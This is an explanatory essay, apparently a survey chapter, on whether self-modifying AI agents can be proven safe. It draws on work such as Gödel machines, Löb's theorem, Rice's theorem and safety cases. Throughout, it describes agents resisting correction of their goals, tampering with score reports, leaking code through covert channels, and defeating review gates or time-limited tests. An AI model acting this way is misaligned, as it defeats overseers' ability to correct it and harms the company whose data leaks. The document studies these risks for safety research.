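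"Harmless" also has a limited meaning here. A realistic agent preserves its original utility function even if its designers specified it badly, so it would resist their attempts to correct it. This counts against Loosemore's prediction that a badly designed logical AI would repair itself. The agent might also turn off its own learning or exploration if either lowered its expected score. The theorem also does not rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports false wins.

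The theorem is hard to apply to current systems because a language model does not generate text by calculating any of these three formulas. An assessor could test whether the coding agent tends to protect its instructions, but could not find its value function in the code.

### Small mistakes that grow

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always finds the best action and knows its environment. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) examine realistic agents with four kinds of imperfection. An agent might choose slightly suboptimal actions, have a slightly wrong utility function, hold slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, or discount the future too heavily. Of these, only choosing suboptimal actions can make performance decay over time.

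They call an agent an ε-optimiser if the expected value of its choices is at most ε below the best possible. If such an agent can modify itself, the most it can lose, on average, from step *t* onwards is

min(ε/γ^(*t* − 1), 1/(1 − γ))

The second term is the most that can be lost, and the first comes from discounting. Suppose a later version will lose an amount δ from step *t* onwards. Measured from the start, discounting shrinks this loss to γ^(*t* − 1) × δ. The first policy still counts as nearly optimal if the discounted loss is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(*t* − 1).

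Here is how the worst-case losses compare when γ is 0.9, the most an agent can lose is 10, and each error is 0.01:

| Imperfection | Step 1 | Step 23 | Step 45 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices slightly below the best | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Slightly wrong utility function | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Slightly wrong beliefs | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

Wrong beliefs cause a much larger loss at first, but the loss does not grow. An agent that optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong knowledge has no reason, by its own standards, to become a worse agent, so its successors do no worse than it does. The same is true of an agent that discounts the future too heavily.

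Tětek and colleagues construct a chain of policies, each of which installs the next, to show that the growing losses can occur. The early policies always take the good action and the later ones always take a worthless one. The switch comes late enough that the first policy loses only ε by starting the chain. An agent that could not modify itself, and whose one policy stayed within ε of the best in every situation, would never lose more than ε.

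When ε is zero, the bound gives the reassuring 2016 result for realistic agents. If ε is even slightly above zero, the bound eventually allows the agent to lose everything, and Tětek and colleagues think perfect optimisation is probably unattainable in any complex environment. The 2016 result therefore cannot show that a real agent is safe, even one that evaluates changes in the realistic way.

But these are worst cases, and an imperfect agent may do better. The paper assumes that the agent can make any modification at any time and that no human operator ever corrects it. The decay also matters only if we give the distant future more weight than the agent's discount factor does. This is likely when designers introduced discounting just to make planning easier to compute.

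The speed of the decay depends on the design. With γ at 0.99 and the same ε, the bound takes about 900 steps to reach total loss instead of 66. An assessor would therefore need to know how accurately an agent optimises, how heavily it discounts and how long it will run without correction. These numbers are specific to each design, as holders of this view would expect, but they also mean that any favourable verdict holds only for a limited time.

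### Turbojets and safety cases

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, makes the practical case for this view. In a half-joking Facebook post quoted in Muehlhauser's *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016), he said that a robot takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes, and compared them to building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off.

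In his better-known comparison, quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, LeCun says that worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI today is like worrying about turbojet safety in 1920, years before anyone had run a turbojet. He expects engineers to make AI safe through repeated refinement, as they did with cars and planes. Mistakes may hurt some people, he says, but will not wipe out humanity. He told TIME that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. TIME's editors noted that thousands of passengers died during the trial and error that made flying safe.

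LeCun's argument depends on his belief that nobody yet has a good design for a superintelligent system. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) reports that he still considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, there is no superintelligent design to assess yet, but systems like the coding agent already need assessing.

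In mature engineering fields, a standard way to assess a particular design is the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began to require safety cases from operators of offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Each operator has to identify what could go wrong on its own installation and explain why its precautions are enough, rather than only follow a list of rules.

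A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For the coding agent, the main claim might be that the agent will never send the company's code outside the company's network. This could rest on three smaller claims:

- All traffic from the agent passes through equipment that blocks outgoing connections.
- The agent cannot change the settings of that equipment.
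- The agent has no other way to send information out, such as a shared folder that an outside contractor can read.

Engineers could support the first claim by trying to send files from the agent's machine, and the second by checking who holds the passwords. The third is harder to support because they would have to think of every possible route.

The argument depends on a fixed specification, because evidence about one version may not apply to the next. For example, aviation regulators require engine makers to show that the casing can contain a fan blade that breaks off at full speed. A manufacturer that later changed the blades or the casing could not simply rely on the old test.

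Judging a design safe also requires knowing its operating conditions and having evidence of how it behaves in them. The first Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket built up horizontal speed faster, so a number became too large for the software to handle, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. The evidence for the software's safety had come from Ariane 4, which flew a different path.

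### Too many designs and too little time

Assessing every design would take a lot of assessors. Suppose 1,000 companies use the coding agent and each copy saves one new script a day. The copies would start to differ on their first day, and if one person needs a day to assess a new version, keeping up would take 1,000 people. Aviation avoids this problem because one certificate covers every aircraft of the same type, and maintenance keeps the aircraft close to the certified design.

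Assessors could instead concentrate on the designs that might do serious harm. This is sensible, but they would have to decide which designs to leave out before examining them, and that would require some judgement about classes of design.

An assessment might also come too late. Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown* reports that LeCun told the BBC an advanced AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that people would not build it if they realised it was unsafe. *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* quotes him as saying that, at worst, nobody will find a way to make such systems safe, so nobody will deploy them. The post objects that this amounts to claiming there is no risk at all.

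LeCun's reply works only if people discover the danger before it causes serious harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, so even testing can hurt outsiders. Goertzel and LeCun can answer that the damage was limited and that engineers learned from it, as investigators learn from a plane crash. The disagreement is about how bad the first serious failure would be. Repeated refinement works if people can recover from each mistake, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a mistake with superintelligence would leave nobody to try again. Aviation's record can't settle this, because no plane crash could have killed everyone.

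A design that rewrites itself is also a problem because it has no fixed specification. One reply is to assess the design together with its rules for change, and to base the argument on parts the agent cannot edit. The case for the coding agent takes this approach, since a new script can affect the case's three claims only by opening a new route out of the network or gaining access to the equipment's settings.

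How much this achieves depends on where designers put the boundary. Claims about the launcher and supervisor in Ouroboros would still hold after the agent changed itself. But the agent can edit its reviewing logic, so a safety case that relied on the quality of its reviews would need new evidence after each such edit.

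## The view that a class can be certified if it is built to preserve a property

The safety case for the coding agent rests on network equipment that the agent cannot change. The argument does not depend on which language model the agent runs or which tools it has written, so it would cover any agent behind the same equipment. Several computer scientists hope to certify much larger classes in this way. They would choose a property, build systems so that no permitted change can destroy it, and prove this once for the whole class.

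### Proof by invariant

Suppose a counter starts at 0 and the only permitted change is to add 2. The counter will always show an even number. We know this without looking at its later values, because 0 is even and adding 2 to an even number gives another even number. Evenness is an *invariant* of this counter, a property that holds at the start and that every permitted change preserves.

The same method works for a self-modifying design. Let *v*₀ again be the starting version, and let Inv(*v*) mean that version *v* has the invariant. A proof of safety needs three parts:

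- The starting version has the invariant: Inv(*v*₀).
- Every permitted change preserves it: if Inv(*v*), and a permitted change turns *v* into *w*, then Inv(*w*).
- The invariant guarantees safety: if Inv(*v*), then Safe(*v*).

Every version in the reachable set is a finite number of changes away from *v*₀, and each change preserves the invariant, so the invariant holds for all of them. This is true even if the set is infinite, and nobody has to inspect any successor.

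For the coding agent, the hard part is choosing the invariant. One obvious candidate, "no script in the folder sends code outside the company", fails because the agent is allowed to write a new script that uploads a file. The candidate is true at the start and would stop the agent's scripts from leaking code, but the agent's permitted changes don't preserve it.

A better candidate for the invariant describes the network equipment, here a filter on a separate machine that drops anything addressed outside the company. The invariant is that all traffic passes through the filter and that the filter still has its original rules. Engineers can confirm that both conditions hold at the start by checking the cables and the rules. A permitted change alters only the contents of the folder, so it affects neither condition. While both conditions hold, the filter drops any code that a script tries to send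 to an outside address.

This proof does not rule out a new script changing the filter's rules indirectly, by sending a malformed message that exploits a bug in the filter. To exclude this possibility, engineers would have to show that the filter behaves correctly for every message it could receive, including messages that no existing tool would send. This is hard, but much easier for a filter of a few hundred lines than for a language model with billions of weights.

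The finished proof would apply to every agent that keeps its lasting changes inside such a folder and sends its traffic through such a filter. It would therefore support the claim that every design in a class is safe, including designs with models nobody has trained yet. But it covers only the changes engineers have described. A proof about folders and messages does not rule out that a more capable model might persuade an employee to move a cable.

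### The Gödel machine

The filter works because it never changes. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a more ambitious system in which every part of the software can change, including the part that approves changes. The machine starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world, which might perform poorly, and a second program that searches for proofs that a rewrite would be an improvement.

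The search begins from axioms stored in the machine. They describe how each hardware instruction alters the memory, what resources actions use, which inputs count as rewards, and what the designers know about the environment. They also include the rules of arithmetic and probability, the machine's starting code, and a utility function, usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. A machine can contain a full description of its own code without paradox, just as a program can print its own text.

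The proof searcher tests short programs that write proofs. These programs can add a line to a proof only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording something they have read in the machine's memory, so they cannot write an invalid proof. The search proceeds in rounds and gives more time to programs with a higher prior probability, which in practice means shorter ones. If a program with probability *P* would find the proof in *f* steps, the whole search takes on the order of *f*/*P* steps. That can be extremely slow. For a program of 100 instructions, each chosen from two possibilities, 1/*P* is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

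Alongside each proof, the searcher prepares a candidate rewrite. The machine runs the rewrite only after proving what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

*u*(switch to the rewrite at time *t*) > *u*(keep searching at time *t*)

Here *u* is the utility function. The time *t* lies slightly in the future, because checking the proof and making the switch take time.

Schmidhuber then proves a global optimality theorem. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. The result is global even though the machine compares only these two options, because the value of continuing to search already includes every better rewrite the searcher might find later. The machine therefore won't make a small gain that would cause it to miss a larger one. The value of switching likewise includes all the changes the new code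 will make, which is Schmidhuber's answer to people who ask what stops later changes from being destructive.

The theorem resembles a proof by invariant, because the machine must prove that each change is an improvement before making it. However, the proof shows only that the change raises expected utility according to the axioms. Schmidhuber notes that the machine could replace its utility function if doing so raised expected utility under the old one. In an environment where the best strategy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, the machine might delete its proof searcher. It might also spend 10 years of a 100-year life building faster hardware from the physical resources around it, much as Omohundro's argument predicts.

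Suppose the coding agent is a Gödel machine that earns 1 point for each bug it fixes and loses 1,000 points if it leaks the company's code. It finds a diagnostic tool that would fix 50 more bugs over its lifetime and has a 1% chance of causing a leak. The tool would raise the agent's expected score by 50 − (0.01 × 1,000) = 40 points, so it counts as an improvement. But an invariant that forbids leaks would rule the tool out, because it could cause a leak.

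Engineers could write a different utility function that gives every possible leak the lowest score, since Schmidhuber allows functions that score the worst case instead of the average. But the safety would then come from that function and not from the optimality theorem, which also holds for a machine that earns points by leaking code.

The axioms are another weak point, because they can be consistent and still be false. If one wrongly states that an address is inside the company, the machine could validly prove that sending code there is harmless.

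Later systems named after the Gödel machine have mostly given up the proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues try to approximate the optimal machine using coding agents that edit their own programs. They found a mismatch between an agent's score on a programming benchmark and its potential to improve itself further.

### Löb's theorem and the problem of successors

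Before a Gödel machine can replace its proof searcher, it has to prove that the new searcher will make good decisions later. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) identified a logical obstacle to this. They called an agent "tiling" if it would approve building agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

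Suppose an agent A takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system *T*, that the action is safe. A is considering building a successor, B, that would follow the same rule, also using *T*. If B is more intelligent, A can't predict exactly what B will do. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares study how an agent can reason reliably about future versions that are far more intelligent than itself. A does know that B will act only on proofs in *T*. If everything *T* proves is true, then everything B does will be safe, so A needs to prove that *T*'s proofs can be trusted.

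Löb's theorem, published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955, rules this out. Let □φ mean "*T* proves φ", where φ is any statement, and suppose that *T* is consistent and includes basic arithmetic. Then:

If *T* proves (□φ → φ), then *T* proves φ.

*T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. For agent A, φ is a statement about an action B might take in the future, such as "deleting this file is safe". A has no proof of φ yet, so it would have to rely on B's proof. If *T* could prove its own reliability for every statement, it could prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

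The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself and amounts to "if *T* proves this sentence, then φ". Logicians can construct such a sentence in any system with enough arithmetic. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If *T* proves ψ, then *T* also proves that it proves ψ. Putting this together with what ψ means, *T* proves φ. *T* can carry out this reasoning about itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
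2. By assumption, *T* proves □φ → φ. Combining the two gives □ψ → φ.
3. But □ψ → φ is exactly what ψ means, so *T* has now proved ψ.
4. *T* can therefore prove □ψ, and with the result of step 2 it proves φ.

So A cannot approve B this way, even if B is an exact copy of A. The theorem limits an agent that certifies successors that reason in the same logic it does. It does not imply that B is unsafe, and it does not stop a person who reasons in a stronger system from proving B safe.

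One way around this problem is to give each successor a weaker logic. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the axiom that everything *T*₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₃ can approve a successor that uses *T*₂, which can approve one that uses *T*₁, but the chain stops at *T*₀, after three rewrites. Engineers could start much higher, say at *T*₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, but each new version would still reason in a weaker system than the one before, even though the rewrites are meant to improve the AI.

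An endless chain in which each version trusts the next causes a different problem, which Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. On Monday it reasons that Tuesday's version will either press the button or make sure a later version does, so it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them presses the button. In their model, simple attempts to avoid Löb's theorem either permit this mistake or leave the agent unable to approve successors it should accept.

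The forum post *Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* argues that any agent that acts on its own proofs already believes, outside its logic, that the logic is sound, and can apply this belief to other agents' proofs too. This seems a reasonable account of how people trust one another's proofs. But if A uses the belief as a premise when predicting B, then *T* and the belief together form a larger system. If B also relies on that larger system, Löb's theorem applies to that system too. A certificate based on this approach would have to list the soundness of the logic as an assumption.

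The simplest workaround is to keep one part fixed. One commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, favours work that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm, while the AI it produces can still become very powerful. The coding agent's filter is a small example. The system never has to approve a new filter, so Löb's theorem does not apply. The drawback is that the system can never improve the fixed part, and any flaw in it will last until people repair it.

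The notes *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allow for error instead of requiring proof. If an agent misjudges its best future action by some amount, it can overrate self-modification by only about that amount. This result is reassuring only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, and the notes do not show that it will.

Löb's theorem therefore matters very little for a class of agents that engineers certify from outside, although it matters a great deal for a Gödel machine that rewrites its own standard of proof. The more recent proposals mostly concern systems in which some part remains fixed.

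### Building from proven parts

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) starts from Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible AI whether its outputs are acceptable. The paper concludes that engineers should stop trying to check arbitrary systems and build only systems that come with a proof.

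The proposal starts with a finite set of basic models that engineers have proved acceptable, along with operations that preserve acceptability. Engineers then build only systems they can make by applying those operations to the models a finite number of times. These possible systems form an endless list, called an enumerable set, and the proof for each system follows from the proofs for its parts.

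An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), illustrates this with halting, the property of always finishing. One layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always finishes, and so does any finite stack of layers. Safety doesn't pass from parts to wholes as easily. One harmless tool might read a company's code and another might post text to a public web page, but together they can leak the code. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteed halting makes alignment possible to check but does not make a system aligned.

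For alignment itself, Melo and colleagues use a judge, a function that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. Judging a network's outputs for every possible input is impractical, because even a 300-bit input has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. Their more practical method is to judge each output as the network produces it and replace any that fails with a harmless one prepared in advance. The judge therefore approves everything that leaves the system, even if the network's weights change.

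The judge can assess an output only if the network finishes producing it. Even if a language model always finishes, an agent built on it can run forever, because a program can call the model in an endless loop. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps, after which no input could restart it.

This would change the coding agent's job considerably. Each bug fix ends, but the company keeps assigning new ones and the folder carries over, so the series of jobs has no fixed end. An agent could write one harmless-looking piece of a script in each of three jobs and have a working upload tool after the third. To meet the requirement, the company might have to retire each agent after a fixed number of jobs and judge the whole series together.

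The greatest practical difficulty, as Melo and colleagues say, is writing the judge. The coding agent's judge would have to recognise the company's code. It could search messages for passages copied from the code, but the agent might rename the variables, translate the program into another language or describe the algorithm in plain English. Someone has to decide whether such a description counts as code. A mistake in the judge affects every system in the class, and Melo and colleagues point out that the same method could produce systems that are provably misaligned.

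### A limit on what an agent can become

A class might also preserve the ability to learn reliably. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, first titled "Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents", examines when a learner that modifies itself keeps this ability. By the paper's standard, a learner is reliable if, with enough examples, it will probably choose a rule almost as accurate as the best one available to it, whatever process generates the examples.

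The answer depends on capacity, which the paper measures with the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a learner's available rules can label in every possible way. Suppose an agent sorts points on a line into two groups using the sign of a polynomial, and may raise the degree whenever that improves its fit to the data. For polynomials of degree *d*, the VC dimension is *d* + 1. An agent that has reached degree 19 can therefore match any labels on 20 different points, even labels chosen by coin toss. A perfect score on those points is then no evidence of how well it will label new ones.

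The paper's main theorem is that an agent keeps its learning guarantee if and only if the set of all rules it could ever reach by modifying itself has a finite VC dimension.

The invariant must limit the capacity of a fixed collection that contains every version's rules, because limiting each version separately is not enough. Suppose every version of an agent has exactly one rule, so each has a VC dimension of 0. If the versions together include every possible rule, the collection has unlimited capacity. An assessor who checked the capacity of one version at a time would pass them all.

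The paper's gate enforces the limit and also requires better results on separate data. But an agent that can edit the gate may have an incentive to weaken it. Designers could make the gate impossible to edit, enforce it from outside, or require every change to the gate to preserve the limit. The paper acknowledges that the last option leads to a regress, since whatever checks those changes must also be protected, and does not claim to solve it.

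Finite capacity alone is easy to achieve. For yes-or-no questions, a collection of *N* rules has a VC dimension of at most log₂ *N*. The coding agent's one-megabyte folder has 2 to the power 8,000,000 possible contents, so with frozen weights the agent has a VC dimension of at most 8,000,000 and meets the condition without any special precautions.

A useful guarantee is much harder to get. With capacity *K* and *m* examples, the guaranteed bound on error above that of the best available rule is roughly proportional to √(*K*/*m*). Ignoring constants, reducing it to 0.1 would take 800 million examples, which is more bugs than any company has. A tighter limit on capacity would reduce the number of examples needed but might exclude the tools that make the agent useful. The agent may do far better in practice, since the guarantee must cover the worst possible source of examples.

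Learning well is also different from being safe, because an agent could efficiently learn how to get code past a filter. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* connects the two by treating human feedback and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour as signals that an agent has to learn from. If the agent's capacity grows without limit, what it learns from a finite number of corrections may no longer carry over to new situations. Limited capacity would then help keep the agent correctable, but people would still have to give it the right corrections. The theorem also assumes that examples come independently from one unchanging source, and an agent that rewrites itself may well change the data it encounters.

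### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches that aim for safety guarantees about advanced AI by combining three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it will fail to. The paper argues that developers should have to demonstrate such guarantees once their systems pass certain levels of risk or capability, and compares this with the high standards that already apply to critical infrastructure.

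For a self-modifying system, the verifier could either prove an invariant at the start or examine each new version before it runs. Verification has become more practical since the proposal appeared. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes systems that accept a change to themselves only if it comes with a proof. A language model can write both the change and the proof. Nobody has to trust the model, because a small proof-checking program rejects mistakes.

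Amin demonstrates this on an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that can change its own rule for applying functions. Evaluating the expression (2 3 4) means applying the number 2 to 3 and 4, which would normally be an error. One proposed change makes the expression mean multiplication, so it gives 24. The gate accepts this change because the proof shows that it only adds to what the interpreter could already do, so (+ 1 2), for example, still gives 3. The gate refuses another change, which would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

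The invariant is that the modified interpreter gives the same result as the original wherever the original gave one. It holds after any number of accepted changes, including changes nobody has thought of yet. The interpreter can even change a gate's rules, as long as the change passes another gate one level up. The proof-checker remains fixed, so this is a more flexible form of the fixed meta level. Amin leaves open which combinations of systems and gates could never work together.

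An interpreter is an unusually easy case because its designers can define exactly what it does. The coding agent works in a company, and a world model of a company can easily leave something out. Suppose the company sends customers a new release of its product every month. The agent writes a patch that copies some internal code into a help file, and the engineers ship it. The proof about the filter is still correct, because no forbidden traffic has left the agent's machine, but the code has left the company. The engineers can add product releases to the model once they think of them, but no proof within the model can show that the model includes everything that matters. A probability of failure calculated from the model has the same weakness.

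It is also unclear how much useful work a certified system could do. A filter that blocks all outside traffic prevents the coding agent from reading documentation online. Suppose the company lets it request any of 1,024 approved pages, with no text of its own in the request. The choice of page still carries 10 bits of information to whoever runs the website, so the agent could send out a one-kilobyte file in 800 requests. The company could avoid this by copying the pages onto its own servers, which would keep the agent both useful and contained. An agent that writes to customers has no equally simple solution. Any message it sends might contain confidential information, so the filter would have to interpret the meaning of the messages.

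Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, calls this kind of conflict a "safety–generality tension". His proofs are about methods that would certify highly general AI without ever making a mistake, missing a safe system or taking an impractical amount of time. Engineers who build a certified class do not attempt all of this, because they accept from the start that they will leave out many safe systems that nobody can prove are safe.

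## The view that general verification is impossible

A proof about the coding agent's filter is only as trustworthy as the person or program that checked it. Yampolskiy (2016) argues in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* that any checker can make mistakes, so each checker needs another to check it. This chain usually ends with a human, whose reasoning nobody can verify. He concludes that more checking makes an error less likely but never rules it out, whether in a mathematical proof, ordinary software or an AI.

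Yampolskiy thinks AI makes the problem worse, because a more capable system is harder to predict. He describes capability and control as a "conjugate pair", meaning that people can gain more of one only by giving up some of the other. He also quotes David Jilk, who wrote that there cannot be a "general automated procedure" for verifying that an agent absolutely conforms to a set of rules. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats much of this material as a reason to doubt that people can control advanced AI.

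The endless chain of checkers is a real problem, but it applies to verifying anything, even a pocket calculator, and is not specific to self-modification. Yampolskiy cites estimates of between 2.3 and 50 bugs per thousand lines of code. At those rates, a 300-line filter would contain roughly one to 15 bugs, which is a good reason to check it. If three people check it independently and each misses a given bug one time in ten, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. Yampolskiy accepts that people can increase assurance as far as they are willing to commit resources to checking, so his argument rules out only certainty, which safety cases do not offer. Jilk makes a more ambitious claim about what any automatic procedure could do, based on the theory of computation.

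### From the halting problem to Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. Telling which a given program will do is called the halting problem, and in the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve it for every program and every input. Running the program doesn't always settle the question, because a program that hasn't finished after a year might still finish the next day.

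*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) applies this result to AI. It assumes for the sake of argument that engineers have written a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language. It then argues from the halting problem that the engineers still could not guarantee containment.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, extends the result to almost every question about what programs do. If a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. One such property is sending the company's code outside. The theorem does not apply to whether a program contains the word *upload*, because that depends on the program's text, and a simple search can settle it.

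The proof shows that a perfect checker would solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever leak the company's code. Take any program *A* and any input *i*, and write a new program that does two things:

1. Run *A* on *i* without sending anything out.
2. Send the company's code to an outside address.

The new program leaks the code if *A* finishes, and never leaks it if *A* runs forever. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether *A* finishes, without anyone having to run the new program. Since no algorithm can solve the halting problem, the checker cannot exist. For other properties, the proof uses a different second step, chosen so that reaching it changes whether the program has the property.

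Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example that fits in a few lines of code. The program checks each even number from 4 upward and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it. They have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding a counterexample, so a test that stopped before then would find nothing wrong.

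But if the forbidden action is sending the company's code outside, the same program is harmless behind the coding agent's filter, whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true. The difficulty arises only for a program that could carry out the forbidden action if it reached that step.

Pérez-Acle's preprint also shows that some rules are harder to check than others. For a rule of the form "never do this", an observer can confirm every violation by waiting for it, but no procedure can confirm every case of compliance. For secrecy, no procedure can confirm every violation either. Pérez-Acle counts a program as keeping a secret if it publishes the same thing whichever of two secrets it holds. Suppose an observer runs two copies of the program, each with a different secret, and only one has published a line so far. The program may be leaking, or the other copy may only be slow. This matters for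 the coding agent if the company also wants to prevent disguised leaks, such as a description of its code in plain English.

### A candidate that defeats every gate

A self-modifying system has to compare its current program with a proposed replacement. Moser and colleagues study this comparison in a preprint. They describe their proof tools as classical and claim that the model is the main novelty. The paper comes with a version of its three main theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The Lean version makes an error in the proofs less likely, but it can't show that the model fits real AI systems.

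The model uses a very simple score: *J*(*p*) is 1 if program *p*, given the input 0, finishes and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A gate *V* takes the current program *p* and a candidate *q*, and always finishes with a verdict. It is *sound* if it accepts only improvements and *complete* if it accepts every improvement. Theorem 1 states that no gate can be both.

To prove this, they start with a program *p* that outputs 0. The candidate *q* runs the gate on the pair (*p*, *q*) and then does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

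| Gate's verdict on *q* | Output of *q* | Score of *q* | Gate's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | It accepted a change that is no improvement |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | It rejected a real improvement |

The candidate needs a description of itself to give to the gate. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result from the theory of computation, guarantees that programs with access to their own descriptions exist. The coding agent could write such a program if it had a copy of the company's automatic reviewer. The script would run the reviewer on its own code and fix the bug only if the reviewer rejected the script.

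Moser and colleagues show that the argument extends beyond the simple score to any score that depends only on behaviour, as long as some program can score higher than another. They acknowledge that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, but their proof adds an explicit candidate that exploits the gate, much as a real system might learn to get higher scores from a reward model without doing better work.

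Theorem 2 covers a task that looks easier than judging every candidate. A search program has to find one improvement if the list of proposals contains any, and otherwise report that there is none. The program may also read the code of the generator that produces the list.

Moser and colleagues construct a generator whose first proposal is a candidate *q* and whose other proposals are all copies of *p*. The candidate *q* outputs 0 if the search selects it and 1 otherwise. If the search selects *q*, then *q* is no better than *p*. Selecting a copy of *p* also gains nothing. If the search reports that there is no improvement, it is wrong, because *q* then outputs 1.

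Theorem 1 also rules out any gate that tosses coins and gives the wrong verdict on any pair at most a third of the time, even though *q* cannot predict the tosses (Moser and colleagues, Proposition 1). If such a gate existed, an ordinary program could try every possible sequence of tosses, calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept the candidate if that probability is at least one half. With ten coins, it would try 1,024 sequences. This program would be a gate that uses no randomness and never makes a mistake, which contradicts Theorem 1.

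Keeping the gate secret doesn't restore the guarantee either. An agent that can't see the gate's code can't deliberately build *q* from it, but *q* exists anyway, so the gate still isn't right about every candidate. Secrecy could be useful in practice, because a company cares about the scripts its agent will actually submit, and *q* is unlikely to turn up by chance. This protection weakens, though, as the agent learns about the gate from each acceptance or rejection.

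These theorems don't cover human judgement, because a gate that consults a person is not an algorithm that always finishes. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated loop. But this limit on the theorems doesn't show that people would make better gates. A tired reviewer can approve a bad script, and an agent can learn what a particular reviewer tends to miss.

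### What proofs and time limits can guarantee

A gate can easily achieve soundness alone by rejecting every change, or completeness alone by accepting every change. Safety needs only the equivalent of soundness, because rejecting a good change leaves the system as it was.

A more useful sound gate accepts a change only with a valid proof that it is an improvement, as the Gödel machine does. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements. Suppose the current program runs forever on the input 0, so its score is 0. A replacement that outputs 1 is better, but proving this requires proving that the current program never outputs 1. No sound proof system can do that for every program that runs forever on 0.

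In principle, a computer could list all the changes that a proof-based gate accepts by working through every possible proof. It could not list all the real improvements, because it could then use that list to eventually confirm every case in which a program never outputs 1, and no algorithm can do that. If the gate missed only a finite number of improvements, someone could complete its list by adding them. The gate must therefore miss infinitely many improvements.

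This is probably less serious than it sounds. Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that a given sound rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for the rulebook's certificate of its safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Because the rulebook is sound, it never issues the certificate, so the program never performs the action and is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking code, but a company loses nothing by refusing it. In his simulations of 2.2 million random programs, such obstructions came mainly from programs built to cause them. He suggests that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse.

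Time limits are another way to get a guarantee. In Theorem 3, Moser and colleagues replace the score with *J*_*T*(*p*), which is 1 only if *p* outputs 1 within *T* steps. They also limit the number of proposals and the time for generating each one. A search program can then generate every proposal, run each one along with the current program, and compare the results. With 100 proposals, and a limit of a million steps for generating each proposal and for running each program, this takes about 201 million steps of simulation, which a modern computer can do easily. If any of the 100 proposals improves the bounded score, the search finds one, and it never returns a proposal that doesn't improve it.

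The contrary candidate no longer works. To do the opposite of what the search selects, it would have to run the whole search inside itself. That takes more than *T* steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

The guarantee covers only the bounded score. A script that behaves well for a million steps and then uploads the company's code would pass a million-step test. Moser and colleagues also show that a series of accepted changes can raise the bounded score while the true score falls.

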